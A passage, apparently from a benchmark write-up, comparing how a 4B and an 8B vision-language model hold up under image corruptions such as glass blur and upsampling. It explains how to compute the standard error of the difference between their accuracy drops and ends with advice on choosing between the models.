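| Largest drop at low severity, glass blur (points) | 7.0 ± 1.0 | 8.3 ± 1.2 |
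| Low-severity settings that cost a point or less | 37 of 42 | 31 of 42 |

The figures after ± are one standard error, calculated from the published accuracies and flip rates. A note under such a table should give the prompt, the decoding settings, the image sizes before and after preprocessing, and the benchmark version.

The larger model is slightly more accurate on clean images and on average, but loses more in the worst settings. To judge whether its larger drop under upsampling could be chance, the team needs the standard error of the difference between the two drops:

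$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' losses on individual questions. If the losses are unrelated, *r* is zero and the standard error is 2.4 points, so the difference of 3.9 points could easily be chance. If the models tend to lose the same questions and *r* is above about a third, the difference passes the usual 95% test. Readers can't calculate *r* from the published totals, but they could from a file with each model's answer to each question in each setting, which is a good reason to publish one with the table.

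For varied pictures, the 8B model is probably the better choice. It scores 1.2 points higher than the 4B model on average, and on MMMU-Pro it is ahead both on clean images and in its worst setting. If a product enlarges every picture sixfold, there is no reason to pay for the 8B model, because the 4B model does at least as well on such pictures in this test.
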